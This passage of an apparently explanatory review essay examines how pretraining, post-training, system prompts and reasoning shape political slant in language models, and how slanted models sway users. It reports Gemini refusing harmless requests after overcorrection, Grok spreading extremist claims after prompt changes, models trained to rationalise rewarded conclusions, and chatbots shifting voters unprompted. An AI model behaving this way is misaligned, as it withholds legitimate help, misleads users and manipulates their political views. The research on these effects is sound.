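The reward can also reflect the language model underlying the reward model, as well as the raters' opinions. Developers usually build a reward model by training an existing language model to output a score. Christian and colleagues examined ten leading reward models, built on either Google's Gemma or Meta's Llama, by scoring one-word answers to prompts such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Those built on Gemma gave relatively high scores to words about relationships, and those built on Llama to words about individual achievement. When one developer trained a reward model of each kind on the same comparisons, the Gemma version gave its top score to "Love" and the Llama version to "Freedom".

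Christian and colleagues then trained their own pairs of reward models on identical data. The gap between Gemma and Llama narrowed early in training and then held steady. Removing most of it took roughly 100,000 comparisons, and even that many did not close the gap between these models and ones built on Qwen. Pretraining can therefore affect the formula through both the old probabilities and the reward. However, a preference for "freedom" over "love" is quite different from an opinion on taxation, and nobody has shown that party politics passes into reward models as easily.

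The formula also helps explain why standard comparison data had less effect than the example answers in Bhatia and colleagues' experiments. In two widely used collections, the better and worse answers usually differed in style or length but took much the same position, so the difference in reward had little to do with politics. Bhatia and colleagues describe the resulting changes as minimal, which is fair for abortion. On climate change, however, two of the three methods they tried raised the share of supportive answers by 20 and 27 points, not much less than the effect of WildChat on immigration.

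Bhatia and colleagues then wrote comparisons in which one answer supported a position and the other opposed it. Direct preference optimisation, a method that trains on the pairs without a separate reward model, strongly reinforced a position the model already held but moved the model only part of the way towards the opposite position. Proximal policy optimisation, an older method that uses a reward model, hardly changed the model's positions because its penalty for departing from the starting model was too strong. When they relaxed the penalty, the positions moved further.

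Companies also write down how a chatbot should behave. OpenAI publishes a Model Spec and Anthropic a constitution, and both use these documents in training. A written rule can influence far more answers than a rater could read, including answers to questions its writers never considered.

### From an uneven mix to a stronger lean

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, measured amplification in post-training directly. They took 200 survey questions on which the most common Democratic answer differs from the most common Republican one, and used reworded versions of some of them to build 11 training sets. The share of Democratic answers ran from 0 to 100 percent in steps of ten. After training three base models on each set, they computed

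agreement = Democratic answers / (Democratic answers + Republican answers)

A model that only reproduced a 70 percent mix would score 0.7. On questions the training covered, the models' scores were further from 0.5 than the mix was. Liu and colleagues found this with all five sequences of training methods they tried, and for differences of education and religion as well as party. They also found it when they used the models' full probabilities instead of the single most likely answer, so it isn't just the effect of a low temperature. On questions the training didn't cover, the answers moved in the same direction but less far, and they stopped moving once the mix passed about 70 percent for either side.

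How much the imbalance grew depended more on the training method than on the model or the subject. It grew least when training ended with group relative policy optimisation, which samples several answers to a question and rewards each according to how it compares with the others. If nearly all the samples are the same, there is little to compare, so the model stops changing. Direct preference optimisation doesn't have this limit, which may be why it amplified the imbalance more.

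Some training methods undid a political lean more easily than others. A second round of training on a balanced mix of example answers brought every version of one Llama model close to an even split, even those that had started out entirely Democratic or Republican. Direct preference optimisation on balanced data left the models close to where they had started. With some longer sequences of training rounds, no mix restored the balance.

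The amplification persisted when Liu and colleagues mixed the party opinions with ordinary tasks, which matters because no company would train a chatbot on little but party opinions. However, the models were small and were answering multiple-choice questions. Ceron and colleagues found that OLMo's example answers were more one-sided than its pretraining text, which is more worrying given that training can amplify an imbalance at that stage.

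### Seven models before and after post-training

Another approach is to compare a published base model with the chatbot that the same company made from it, and the results vary. *Benchmarking Gender and Political Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that in earlier studies, mostly based on American questionnaires, post-trained models leaned further left than their base models. *Leveraging In-Context Learning for Political Bias Testing of LLMs* (2025) gives examples of post-training reversing the direction of a bias, most clearly on a question about state security. *Whose Side Are You On?* (2026) tested models on politicians' social media posts and found mainly a shift towards neutrality. The share of neutral answers rose from 3 to 22 percent for a Gemma model, 0 to 11 percent for a Llama model and 5 to 16 percent for a Qwen model.

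Bladon and Bent's study of models' attitudes to countries is the most detailed comparison of this kind. They wrote 79 short scenarios with blanks for the names of two countries. In one, a military aircraft from the first country enters the second country's airspace, and the second shoots it down. The first blames a navigation error, and the second calls the incursion deliberate. Bladon and Bent filled the blanks with all 28 pairs of eight countries and asked each model which country had acted more justifiably.

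To guard against misreading the results, Bladon and Bent wrote versions of each type of scenario that swapped the aggressor and the defender, and they ran every question with the countries in both orders. They also asked which country had acted less justifiably. A model that favours China should switch its answer to that question, while a model that just tends to choose option A will not. They based their main results on the 31 scenarios in which the answers switched reliably.

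The measure is the log-odds, log P(A) − log P(B), averaged over both orders. Zero means no preference, +1 means odds of about 2.7 to 1 in a country's favour, and +3 means about 20 to 1. The table shows how the four Chinese companies' models scored China in English. For the last column, the chat model explained itself in one or two sentences before it answered.

| Model (company) | Base model | Chat model | Chat model, after explaining |
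|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 (Alibaba) | −0.15 | +2.91 | +0.84 |
| Baichuan 2 (Baichuan) | −0.25 | +0.17 | −0.37 |
| GLM 4 (Zhipu) | −1.47 | −0.10 | −2.47 |
| Yi 1.5 (01.AI) | −0.47 | −0.72 | −0.38 |

Post-training raised Qwen's probability of siding with China in a straight choice from about 46 to 95 percent, multiplying the odds by 21. The preference was strongest against Japan and the United States and much weaker against Indonesia and Venezuela. The chat model also favoured an invented country with a Chinese-sounding name, "Zhaodong", over one with an English-sounding name, "Bretherland", so it can't have been relying only on remembered facts about real governments. Telling the model to be as neutral as possible roughly halved the preference.

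Post-training moved the three Western model families, from Meta, Google and the French company Mistral, away from China by 0.72 to 2.04. Bladon and Bent count this as a move towards the maker's side, so six of the seven families moved that way, all except Yi. If each family were equally likely to move either way, a result this lopsided would occur 12.5 percent of the time. A test that also takes the size of the shifts into account gives 3.2 percent, but that result depends heavily on Qwen.

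The count makes the claim about makers look stronger than it is. A model that moves away from China does not necessarily move towards its maker's country, and in English the chat version of Mistral was unfavourable to France, at −1.46. GLM's base model, unlike the other six, had strong preferences from the start, and Bladon and Bent suspect its developers had already given it some post-training. Its shift "towards China" brought it almost exactly to neutral, which one could equally describe as removing a bias. Without GLM, five of six families fit the pattern. Yi's direction depended on a scoring correction, made because the model often begins its answer with a bracket. Before the correction, Yi too seemed to move towards China.

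Even for Qwen, the forced choice may exaggerate the preference a user would see. When the model explained itself before choosing, it tended to pick whichever country was option B. Each country was option B half the time, so China won only about half of the written verdicts, and the preference for it appeared only in the underlying probabilities.

When Bladon and Bent prompted Mistral in French instead of English, its score for France rose from −1.46 to +0.45. This was the only clear example of a model favouring its maker's country when prompted in its maker's language. But the two scores are hard to compare, because the model gave the letters A and B a combined probability of only 9 percent in English, compared with about 60 percent in French. Prompting in Chinese moved five of the seven chat models towards China, but on average the shift was not reliably larger than in their base models.

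All seven models have between 7 and 9 billion weights, and larger ones may behave differently. The matched scenarios also leave out Taiwan, Xinjiang and the other subjects on which Chinese companies' models are likely to have the firmest positions.

### The dispute over where slant begins

Bladon and Bent conclude that post-training creates geopolitical bias. This seems to contradict Ceron and colleagues, who found that OLMo's base model already leaned the same way as its later versions. It is also hard to reconcile with Waight and colleagues' Llama 2 experiment, in which the pretraining text changed the model's answers about China.

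The results may conflict partly because the studies asked about different subjects. Ceron and colleagues asked about matters like welfare and migration, on which the web contains many arguments and, by their count, more on one side. Bladon and Bent asked about invented incidents, so the corpus contained no opinions about them to repeat. A base model might lean clearly one way on free childcare without having any lean on a fictional airspace violation. However, the web is full of opinions about China and the United States, some of which would probably affect the answers.

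It's also possible that the base models had leanings that the questions didn't bring out. The base models in six of the seven families put nearly all their probability on A or B, so they were answering the question in some sense. But a base model imitates many kinds of author. If half of those authors favour China and half oppose it, the average will be close to zero however strongly each one feels. One could test this by putting the same scenario under the masthead of a Chinese state newspaper and then an American one. If the base model leaned heavily in opposite directions, post-training could produce a slant by making one of those voices the default, without creating a new preference.

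Bladon and Bent allow for this possibility, but they think post-training probably gave Qwen its preference, because the chat model showed a preference on the same questions where the base model showed none. But a base model imitating a mix of authors would also show none.

In an earlier study, *Identifying the sources of ideological bias in GPT models through linguistic variation*, Walker and Timoneda (2024) tried to separate the two sources by comparing languages. They chose languages spoken mainly in one country, so that the training text would reflect that country's opinions. They had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 complete the sentence "A woman who has an abortion is" 500 times each in Polish, Swedish and English. Poland is much more conservative on abortion than Sweden. Two people then labelled each completion as liberal or not.

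| Language | GPT-3.5, liberal completions | GPT-4, liberal completions | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polish | 43.4% | 56.6% | +0.53 |
| Swedish | 53.4% | 67.0% | +0.57 |
| English | 49.0% | 95.9% | +3.19 |

Walker and Timoneda attribute the gap between Polish and Swedish to the training text, since it persisted in both models. They attribute the shift in every language to OpenAI's "filtering," the adjustments it made to GPT-4 to reduce biased output. The log-odds, which are not in their paper, fit this account quite well. Those for Polish and Swedish moved by nearly the same amount, as the reward formula predicts if training rewarded the same kind of answer in both languages and left the older difference unchanged. The log-odds for English, where Walker and Timoneda say OpenAI had concentrated its efforts, moved much further.

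The results of a second test fit this pattern less well. Completions against Catalan independence fell from 61 to 39 percent in Spanish and from 31 to 9 percent in Catalan. The gap between the languages stayed at about 30 percentage points, but the log-odds fell more in Catalan (by 1.58) than in Spanish (by 0.90).

Walker and Timoneda write that only filtering can explain the difference between the models, but GPT-4 was a new model, and OpenAI has not disclosed its training data, which may have been more liberal. The study also used one sentence per topic and counted completions with no political content as not liberal, so part of the change could come from GPT-4 giving fewer irrelevant answers.

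The best way to find out which stage of training causes slant is to vary one stage and hold the other fixed, and researchers have done this for both. Bhatia and colleagues trained the same base model on two different sets of example answers and got different positions on immigration. Waight and colleagues gave the same post-training to models with different pretraining and got different positions on China. So neither stage can be the sole source of slant. The pretraining corpus supplies positions and the differences between languages, while post-training has a large influence on which positions appear by default and how strongly. How much each stage contributes to a particular commercial chatbot's slant is unknown, because outsiders rarely have its base model and almost never have its post-training data.

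### Do models take after their makers?

If companies shape their models' opinions, models from different companies and countries should differ even when they answer in the same language. Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of Their Creators*, tested 19 models from the United States, China, Europe, Russia and the Middle East. They asked each model to describe 3,991 politicians, activists and other public figures instead of asking it political questions. They did this in each of the six official United Nations languages that the model supported. In a new conversation, they showed the model its own description and asked how its writer probably felt about the person, from "very negative" to "very positive". They also labelled each figure with causes he or she supported or opposed, such as equality or nationalisation, to see which causes each model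 favoured.

How favorably models described political figures varied with both the prompt language and the maker's region. Western models were more favorable to figures associated with human rights, equality and minority groups, while Chinese models were especially negative about critics of China. The contrast was widest when language and region matched. American models prompted in English described Hong Kong's opposition politicians much more favorably than Chinese models prompted in Chinese did, and Soviet and North Korean leaders less favorably.

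Models from companies in the same country also differed. Among the Chinese models, Alibaba's rated figures associated with sustainability and disadvantaged groups more favourably, while Baidu's favoured those associated with central planning. Among the American ones, Google's Gemini favoured progressive causes, and xAI's Grok favoured national sovereignty and self-reliance. Buyl and colleagues found Anthropic's and OpenAI's models similar to Grok. Few people would expect those three companies to share an ideology, so Grok's slant may not reflect Elon Musk's politics.

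A weakness of the method is that each model judged its own descriptions, so two models could write equally warm accounts of the same senator and rate their warmth differently. Buyl and colleagues also did not try to identify causes. They argue that differences between regions within one language must come partly from design choices, but those choices include which text to train on as well as what to reward. The study appeared in *npj Artificial Intelligence* in 2026. Tijl De Bie, a co-author, conceded in Dolan (2026), *AI models tend to reflect the political ideologies of their creators*, that each effect may be fairly small on its own.

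*Do language models favor their home countries?* found more mixed results when it asked four models to rate leaders and countries from 1 to 5 in March 2025. DeepSeek rated Xi Jinping higher than the three Western models did, and higher still in simplified Chinese. But it consistently rated Emmanuel Macron above Xi, and it rated Taiwan and Japan highest of the seven countries, regions and organisations in the test. France's Mistral did not rate Macron higher than the other models did. Grok rated Volodymyr Zelenskyy very favourably while Musk was publicly attacking him.

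A company that wanted to favour its own government is unlikely to have arranged these results, and the study suggests that DeepSeek inherited much of its outlook from English-language journalism. The study also found signs of a later adjustment. Before rating Xi, DeepSeek wrote in its reasoning that the topic was highly sensitive and mentioned "avoiding commentary on domestic policies". Its final answer declared resolute support for Xi's leadership. The reasoning shows that the model had learned to avoid the subject. The study treats it as direct exposure of a rule, but the model could have learned this behaviour from example answers without anyone writing a rule.

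### Corrections that misfired

A company can also change a model's slant in ways it didn't intend. In February 2024, users of Google's Gemini asked for pictures of German soldiers from 1943 and received images of Black and Asian people in Nazi-era uniforms. Requests for America's founding fathers produced similar results. Google stopped the system from generating images of people. It explained that it had tuned Gemini to show a range of people but had not accounted for requests where a range was plainly wrong. It said the model had also become far more cautious than intended and was refusing harmless requests.

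Google aimed to correct a statistical imbalance, which was reasonable for a request such as "someone walking a dog", where an uncorrected image generator may show white people nearly every time. But the same correction distorted the facts when applied to subjects whose history is known. It produced images of Black soldiers in the Wehrmacht, which nothing in the corpus would have led a model to generate.

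Grok's failures in 2025 came from its instructions. In May, it began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into replies on unrelated subjects. xAI said that someone had made an unauthorised change to the system prompt, the instructions a company places before every conversation, and began publishing Grok's prompts. In July, Grok praised Hitler and posted antisemitic remarks. xAI had recently told it not to shy away from well-substantiated politically incorrect claims. The company blamed an update, live for about 16 hours, that had restored older instructions to be blunt, to be unafraid of offending the politically correct, and to match the tone of the post it was answering. When a post was extremist, matching its tone could mean repeating its views.

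Changing a system prompt leaves the model's weights the same, so it is not post-training. It is much faster and cheaper than post-training, and its effect can vanish as soon as the company restores the old text. Two audits of the same chatbot a week apart could therefore produce different results and both be accurate. Researchers who test a model through its programming interface may also miss instructions that apply only on the company's own website or social network.

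## Whether step-by-step reasoning corrects a slant or defends it

A model's chain of thought might correct a slant without an outside change such as a new system prompt, or it might add arguments for the view the model started with. Reasoning is objective, in the sense of responding to evidence, only if its conclusions don't depend on which side the model favoured at the start.

### Why reasoning can repeat the first answer

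A model writes its reasoning with the same weights that hold the slant. Wan, Jia and Li (2025), in *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, split the process into two stages:

P(R, A | Q) = P(R | Q) · P(A | Q, R)

A slant can affect which reasons a model writes, how it gets from those reasons to an answer, or both. If a model writes arguments for a new tax in 80 percent of its attempts and always gives the answer its arguments support, it will support the tax 80 percent of the time, however careful the arguments look.

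Wan and colleagues tested three small models on multiple-choice questions, first measuring how strongly each model favoured an answer when it replied without reasoning. When the Mistral model started with a strong preference, it wrote shorter reasoning, gave fewer grounds for rejecting the other options and was more likely to keep its initial answer. It mostly stayed wrong when it had started out confident in a wrong answer.

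Reasoning lowered this model's accuracy on common-sense questions from 71 to 69 percent but raised it on mathematics problems from 22 to 34 percent. The other two models improved on both, but much more on mathematics. Wan and colleagues suggest that prior belief matters more on questions that call for background knowledge and interpretation than on those that call for applying rules. Most political questions call for background knowledge and interpretation. But these models had only 7 or 8 billion weights, and the test questions weren't political.

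Step-by-step reasoning can have unpredictable effects on political subjects. In Bladon and Bent's tests, when the models explained their reasoning before answering, Qwen's preference for China weakened, but GLM went from near neutral to strongly unfavourable. We can't tell whether the reasoning improved these judgments, because the border dispute was invented and has no known right answer.

### A test that needs no right answers

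*Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) introduces a test that avoids this problem. It is based on the idea that if you already expect to be more confident tomorrow, you should be more confident today.

Take a reader who thinks there is a 60 percent chance that a minimum wage increase cost jobs and is about to open a new study. Studies of this kind report job losses 80 percent of the time when the losses are real and 20 percent of the time when they are not. The chance that this one reports losses is therefore 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.56. If it does, Bayes' rule (the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence) raises the reader's belief to 0.48 / 0.56, or about 0.86. If it doesn't, the belief falls to 0.12 / 0.44, or about 0.27. The average of the two, weighted by how likely each is, comes to

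0.56 × 0.86 + 0.44 × 0.27 ≈ 0.60

which is where the reader started. The study is bound to change the reader's mind somewhat, but the reader can't say in advance which way the change will go on average. In symbols, if b is the belief before reasoning and Δb is the change,

E[Δb | b = p] = 0 for every p

Statisticians call this the martingale property. To test for it, He and colleagues fitted a straight line to many pairs of starting beliefs and changes:

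Δb = β₀ + β₁ · b + error

The slope β₁ equals the covariance of Δb and b divided by the variance of b, and the covariance is E[Δb · b] − E[Δb] · E[b]. If the expected change is zero at every starting belief, both terms are zero, and so is the slope. A positive slope means that higher starting beliefs tend to rise relative to lower ones, so the starting belief predicts how reasoning will change it. He et al. call this belief entrenchment.

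A slope of zero does not prove that a model is objective. A model that never changed its beliefs would score zero. So would one that moved every belief five points towards the same party, because the intercept, β₀, would absorb the constant shift. The test can detect a model defending its existing views, but it can miss a constant shift to one side.

### What the test found

He and colleagues tested GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash, two DeepSeek models and two Llama 4 models on three kinds of question:

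- forecasts of events that happened after the models' training data ended
- opinions from r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post a view and invite others to argue against it
- decisions on whether a machine learning conference should accept a paper, given its abstract and reviews

Each model was tested with no special instruction, with an instruction to consider that it might be wrong, and with an instruction to argue only for its existing belief. That makes 54 combinations. GPT-4o read each chain of thought and gave a probability for "yes" after every step. Two people did the same for about 20 problems each, and their scores correlated with GPT-4o's at 0.88 and 0.72.

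The slope was positive in 51 of 54 combinations. It averaged 0.103 on the contested opinions and 0.037 on the forecasts. Every model's slope was steeper on opinions than on forecasts under every instruction. Suppose the judge rates a model's belief at 0.5 on one opinion and 0.8 on another. With a slope of 0.103, the second belief should rise by 0.3 × 0.103, or about 0.03, more than the first at the next step. If the slope stayed the same for five steps, the gap would grow from 0.30 to about 0.49.

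The results for paper decisions are less consistent. They include all three negative slopes, which appeared when the model was told to argue only for its existing belief. That instruction should have produced the steepest positive slopes. He and colleagues report an average of 0.086 for these decisions, but they calculated it without the minus signs. With the signs included, the average is 0.057.

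Telling a model to doubt itself barely changed the overall average, which was 0.072 with that instruction and 0.075 with none. Having two copies of a model argue opposite sides worked better on forecasts, where none of the slopes was reliably different from zero. But on paper decisions, every debate produced a positive slope, and most were steeper than those from ordinary step-by-step reasoning.

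A positive slope could also arise because the judge is too cautious after the first step. Its score would then keep moving in the same direction as the conclusion becomes clearer, even if the model's view never changed. But correcting an overcautious first score should improve forecasts, and the combinations with steeper slopes forecast worse. He and colleagues measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the forecast and what happened (1 or 0). Lower is better, and always answering 50 percent scores 0.25. Combinations with a slope near zero scored slightly better than 0.25, and those with a slope of about 0.04 scored worse.

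Random errors in the judge's scores also can't explain the result, because they lower the slope. If the first score is too high by chance, the next will usually be lower.

The link with accuracy is only a correlation, and He and colleagues did not find it for paper decisions. On average, reasoning also moved beliefs slightly closer to the truth, so a model can gain a little from reasoning and still rely too heavily on its first view. The slopes were steepest for opinions, which have no outcome to check against, and it isn't obvious what a probability of "yes" means for a question of values.

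All six models are now old, and only DeepSeek R1 had learned to reason through reinforcement learning, in which software rewards a model for reaching good answers. R1 was the only model with significantly less entrenchment. Its slope on the opinions averaged 0.051, compared with 0.112 for the other five. This is encouraging because companies now train most leading models in a similar way, but R1 is a single model, and He and colleagues say they did not study this kind of training systematically. The models could not look up new evidence, so the test covers how a model reasons with the information it already has.

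A model can make the opposite mistake and give new evidence too much weight. *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026) had models decide whether to convict a defendant as evidence arrived over three rounds. The models followed Bayes' rule fairly well by default, but the order of the evidence affected their verdicts. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds of guilt by a number for each piece of evidence, so the order shouldn't matter. When weak evidence followed strong evidence, the models became much less likely to convict, even if they had been told to update by Bayes' rule.

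### Models with and without a party

Motivated reasoning is psychologists' term for thinking that aims at a conclusion the person already wants, such as agreeing with their party. In *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs*, Pate, He and colleagues (2026) repeated four American experiments first published between 2013 and 2016. In one of the original studies, people who expected to justify their party affiliation agreed more with their party about an energy law. In another, people followed their party on oil drilling and on a bill about young immigrants, but only after reading that the parties were sharply divided.

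Pate and colleagues gave the same texts and questions to ten models from five companies, without assigning the models an identity. They ranked the experimental conditions by average support for the policy and compared the models' ranking with the human one. The highest correlation was 0.53, where 1 would mean the same order, and several were close to zero or negative. Asking some of the models to explain their answers did not produce the human pattern either.

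This doesn't make the models objective. In two of the experiments, Pate and colleagues also asked how strong the arguments on each side were. Among people, these ratings correlated closely with support for the policy (0.79 and 0.90). Among the models, the correlations ranged from 0.38 to 0.77 in one experiment and from 0.19 to 0.66 in the other. A model might therefore rate the case for a policy as stronger without supporting the policy more. Missing answers are also a problem. Only three of the ten models answered often enough to be included in all four experiments, and the reasoning models were especially likely not to answer.

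Models may behave differently when they are assigned a political identity. According to Pate and colleagues, *Persona-assigned large language models exhibit human-like motivated reasoning* (Dash and others, 2025) reports that giving models traits such as a political affiliation biased their performance in ways that resemble motivated reasoning. Pate and colleagues added demographic details in one of their own four experiments and still did not reproduce the human results. The effect of an assigned identity may depend on the details of the identity and the task.

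*Before You Poll with LLMs* (2026) found that an assigned identity can make a model more partisan than the people it is meant to represent. The study matched 523 simulated people to real ones and gave both groups balanced information. The real people became less hostile to the opposing party, while those simulated by GPT-5.1 became more hostile. Those simulated by a DeepSeek model hardly changed their views. In *Political Persuasion and Endorsement in Large Language Models* (2026), models generally did not endorse messages that used persuasion techniques, but giving them a left- or right-wing identity polarised their responses.

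A model told to play a partisan is following an instruction, so these results are weak evidence about how it reasons by default. They do show that a company or user can make it reason like a partisan with a sentence or two of instructions.

Training can also lead a model to use its reasoning to justify a political slant. In *Reasoning Boosts Opinion Alignment in LLMs*, Berdoz, Billeter and colleagues (2026) trained models to write a short rationale before answering a political question, and rewarded them when the answer matched that of a particular voter, candidate or party. One question was whether the model agreed that unequal opportunities are no great cause for concern. Before training, a Llama model disagreed, arguing that everyone deserves an equal shot. After training on the answers of a right-leaning American, it agreed, arguing that some inequality is necessary to reward hard work.

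The training data contained that voter's answers but not the reasons for them. The model had learned to produce arguments that led to the rewarded conclusion, which is close to how psychologists define motivated reasoning. When the reward doesn't depend on whether the conclusion is correct, reinforcement learning can therefore make a model better at reasoning without making it more objective.

### Whether longer reasoning helps

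If reasoning corrects bias, more of it should correct more. Kraishan (2026), in *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, tested this with 30 business decisions covering six well-known biases. One was anchoring, the tendency of an irrelevant number to pull an estimate towards it. Each decision came in two versions that differed only in a detail that shouldn't matter, and the score was

s = k · (μ_T − μ_C) / (n − 1)

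Here μ_T and μ_C are the average answers with and without the detail, and n is the number of options on the answer scale. The factor k is +1 or −1, chosen so that a positive score means the answers shifted in the direction people's answers typically do.

Kraishan collected 12,350 answers from seven models and asked the reasoning models to use up to 1,024, 4,096 or 8,192 tokens for reasoning. Their token use did not match these settings. Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged only 620 tokens at the highest setting, GPT-5.1 used about 117 at all three, and DeepSeek R1 and a Qwen model often went over the lowest limit. Kraishan therefore compared bias with the number of tokens each model actually used.

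No model became reliably less biased as it reasoned for longer. The reasoning models were slightly more biased than similar models answering without reasoning, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance. Anchoring shifted answers by about a sixth of the scale and was as strong with the longest reasoning as with none. Telling models to repeat every number in the question before answering slightly reduced anchoring on all five decisions that tested it, but this could also be due to chance.

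In all seven of Kraishan's models, the result for confirmation bias (favouring evidence for what one already believes) ran in the opposite direction from the human bias. This fits poorly with He and colleagues' findings, but with only five decisions per bias, Kraishan could not establish that the reversal was real. Newer models may have less of this bias, or the two studies may have measured different things. None of Kraishan's decisions were political. No model averaged more than about 3,400 tokens on any of them, so the study can't rule out a benefit from much longer reasoning.

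Studies of social stereotypes also give mixed results. In *Mechanics of Bias and Reasoning*, Pearman, Osborne and colleagues (2026) gave five models questions about gender with too little information to answer, so the right response was always some version of "cannot be determined". Asking a small Llama model to think step by step raised its share of right responses from 43 to 76 percent on one set of questions. On another set, the same request lowered the share from 85 to 68 percent for QwQ, a model trained to reason.

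### Forecasting

The best evidence that AI systems can weigh evidence well on social and political subjects comes from forecasting. A forecaster has to combine incomplete and conflicting information, can't look up the answer, and loses points for letting hopes affect a probability. *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (Hindustan Times, 2026) reports that in September 2026 an AI system won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal forecasting contest open to people and machines, for the first time. AFP reported in October that AI systems had taken the top two places.

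In another Metaculus contest, ten professional forecasters competed as a team against a team of the ten best bots. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the professionals' lead in each season:

| Season | Professionals' lead (points per question) |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | 11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | 8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | 17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | 20.03 |
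| Spring 2026 | 1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | 0.26 |

The summer result is a statistical tie. If the two teams were equally good, a gap at least that large would appear about 94 percent of the time. Individually, four of the professionals still beat every bot. A team of all 274 bots lost to the professionals by about 12 points per question, so using more bots did not produce better forecasts.

De Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, describes a change of mind. A year earlier he had written that the best language models could not compete with the best people on social and political questions. He now thinks that AI forecasters are close to the best people and can reason through a question as a skilled person would, though he also works with a company that builds them. Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reached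 a similar conclusion in July 2026 on a separate benchmark. (Superforecasters are people with an exceptional record of accurate predictions.)

By contrast, in He and colleagues' study, many combinations of model and instruction forecast worse than a coin toss. However, the comparison isn't a clean test of reasoning. The models in that study had no access to outside information. Alexander (2026) writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that the best AI forecasters are usually specialised systems, with forecasting software built around a model, and puts general-purpose models about six months behind them.

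Some of the AI systems' judgment may also come from market prices. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that if an AI system relies on these prices, its forecasts will move whenever the market does, even if the market is overreacting. Good Judgment provides human forecasts to clients, so it has a commercial interest in the comparison, but the objection is reasonable. A system that copies a betting market may avoid a political slant because bettors on both sides have already influenced the price.

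A good forecasting record could also hide a modest slant. If an event has a true probability q and the forecast is f, the expected Brier score is

q(1 − q) + (f − q)²

Suppose a governing party has a 50 percent chance of winning an election, and a model slanted towards it gives 60 percent. The expected score on that question rises only from 0.25 to 0.26. Many of the contest's questions, such as how many cars Tesla will deliver in a quarter, have little to do with politics. If one question in ten is about party politics, the average over the whole contest rises by 0.001, too little to notice. A better test for slant would sort only the political questions by which party the outcome would please, and check whether the errors favour one side.

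### Questions with no answer to check

Success at forecasting may not carry over to political argument. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see a "growing chasm" between AI systems' performance on easily verified tasks and on open-ended ones. When they asked leading AI agents to do open-ended AI research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the resulting papers.

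Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising an MIT Technology Review article, describes similar results from METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities. METR's researchers asked models to design new tests of AI systems and found none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, which is the closest of these tasks to weighing a political case. But METR found that models are still improving exponentially on tasks that software can check. The article's explanation for the gap is that reinforcement learning works best when software can check the answer, as in mathematics and programming.

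That explanation would also fit the slopes in He and colleagues' study, which were nearly three times as steep on contested opinions as on forecasts. A model rewarded for correct answers loses reward when it keeps a wrong first answer. On abortion or immigration, a rater may prefer the argument that sounds best. But five of the six models had no special training in reasoning, so the difference in their slopes probably has other causes too. A model could also be bad at assessing philosophical arguments without being slanted, if it were equally bad for every side.

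Many political questions fall between the two kinds because they depend on what a policy would do. Forecasters call these conditional questions. One example is whether unemployment would be higher a year later if the government raised the minimum wage. Such questions are hard to score because nobody can observe what employment would have been had the government chosen differently. Alexander lists conditional forecasting among the tasks that AI systems have not yet shown they can do as well as ordinary forecasting. The contests are therefore better evidence that a model can predict whether a government will raise the minimum wage than that it can predict how the increase would affect jobs.

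## How a slant can spread to readers and grow in later models

A model's answer goes to a reader, and some of its text ends up on the web, where developers collect training text. Lee (2023), in *On the Amplification of Linguistic Bias through Unintentional Self-reinforcement Learning*, described how this could become a loop:

1. A model absorbs a slant from its training text and repeats it in its answers, perhaps sharpened by a low temperature.
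2. Readers move towards the slanted view, or publish text that the model wrote for them.
3. Developers gather this new text and train a later model on it.
4. The later model learns from a more slanted corpus, and the cycle repeats.

Lee argued that removing machine-written text from the corpus would not fully break the loop, because people who have picked up a model's habits reproduce them in their own writing. Lee had no data and was thinking mainly of vocabulary, tone and style, but the argument applies equally to politics. Lee also expected users to notice and discard openly biased text, though later experiments give some reason to doubt that they would.

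### Conversations with slanted models

In *Hidden Persuaders*, Potter, Lai and colleagues (2024) studied the slant that commercial models already had. They recruited 935 registered American voters while Joe Biden and Donald Trump were the expected candidates for president. Of these, 695 discussed the candidates' policies with Claude 3 Opus, Llama 3 or GPT-4 Turbo for five exchanges. The other 240 wrote down their own thoughts. Nobody had told the models to persuade anyone, but all three favoured Biden, even when talking to Trump's supporters.

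Participants divided 100 points between the two candidates before and after the conversation. Biden's average rose from 50.8 to 52.4. When Potter and colleagues counted each person as a vote for whichever candidate had more points, Biden's lead grew from 0.7 to 4.6 percentage points. The change looks larger by this measure partly because someone who moved from 50 points to 51 counts as a new Biden voter. Compared with the control group, a conversation added 1.5 to 2.3 points to Biden's score, depending on the model.

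It is less clear that the slant caused the change. GPT-4 was the least slanted of the three models but had the largest effect relative to the control group. Some Trump supporters complained of bias and became firmer in their support for him. But among people who began exactly in the middle, more slanted replies were associated with larger shifts. Potter and colleagues do not establish which feature of the conversations caused the shifts.

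In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024) tested the effect of slant more directly by assigning it at random. They instructed GPT-3.5 to be liberal, conservative or neutral, then had 299 Democrats and Republicans talk to one of the three versions without knowing which. In one task, participants acted as a mayor dividing money among four services. After talking to the conservative version, Democrats cut education's share by 5.7 percentage points on average and raised the share for veterans' services by 5.5. Republicans who talked to the liberal version raised education's share by 5.0 points and cut public safety's by 6.6.

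In the other task, participants gave opinions on little-known subjects such as covenant marriage, a form of marriage that is harder to end. They again tended to move towards the model's side, with some exceptions. On subjects that liberals usually support, the liberal version moved people no further than the neutral one, because the neutral version had already moved members of both parties to the left.

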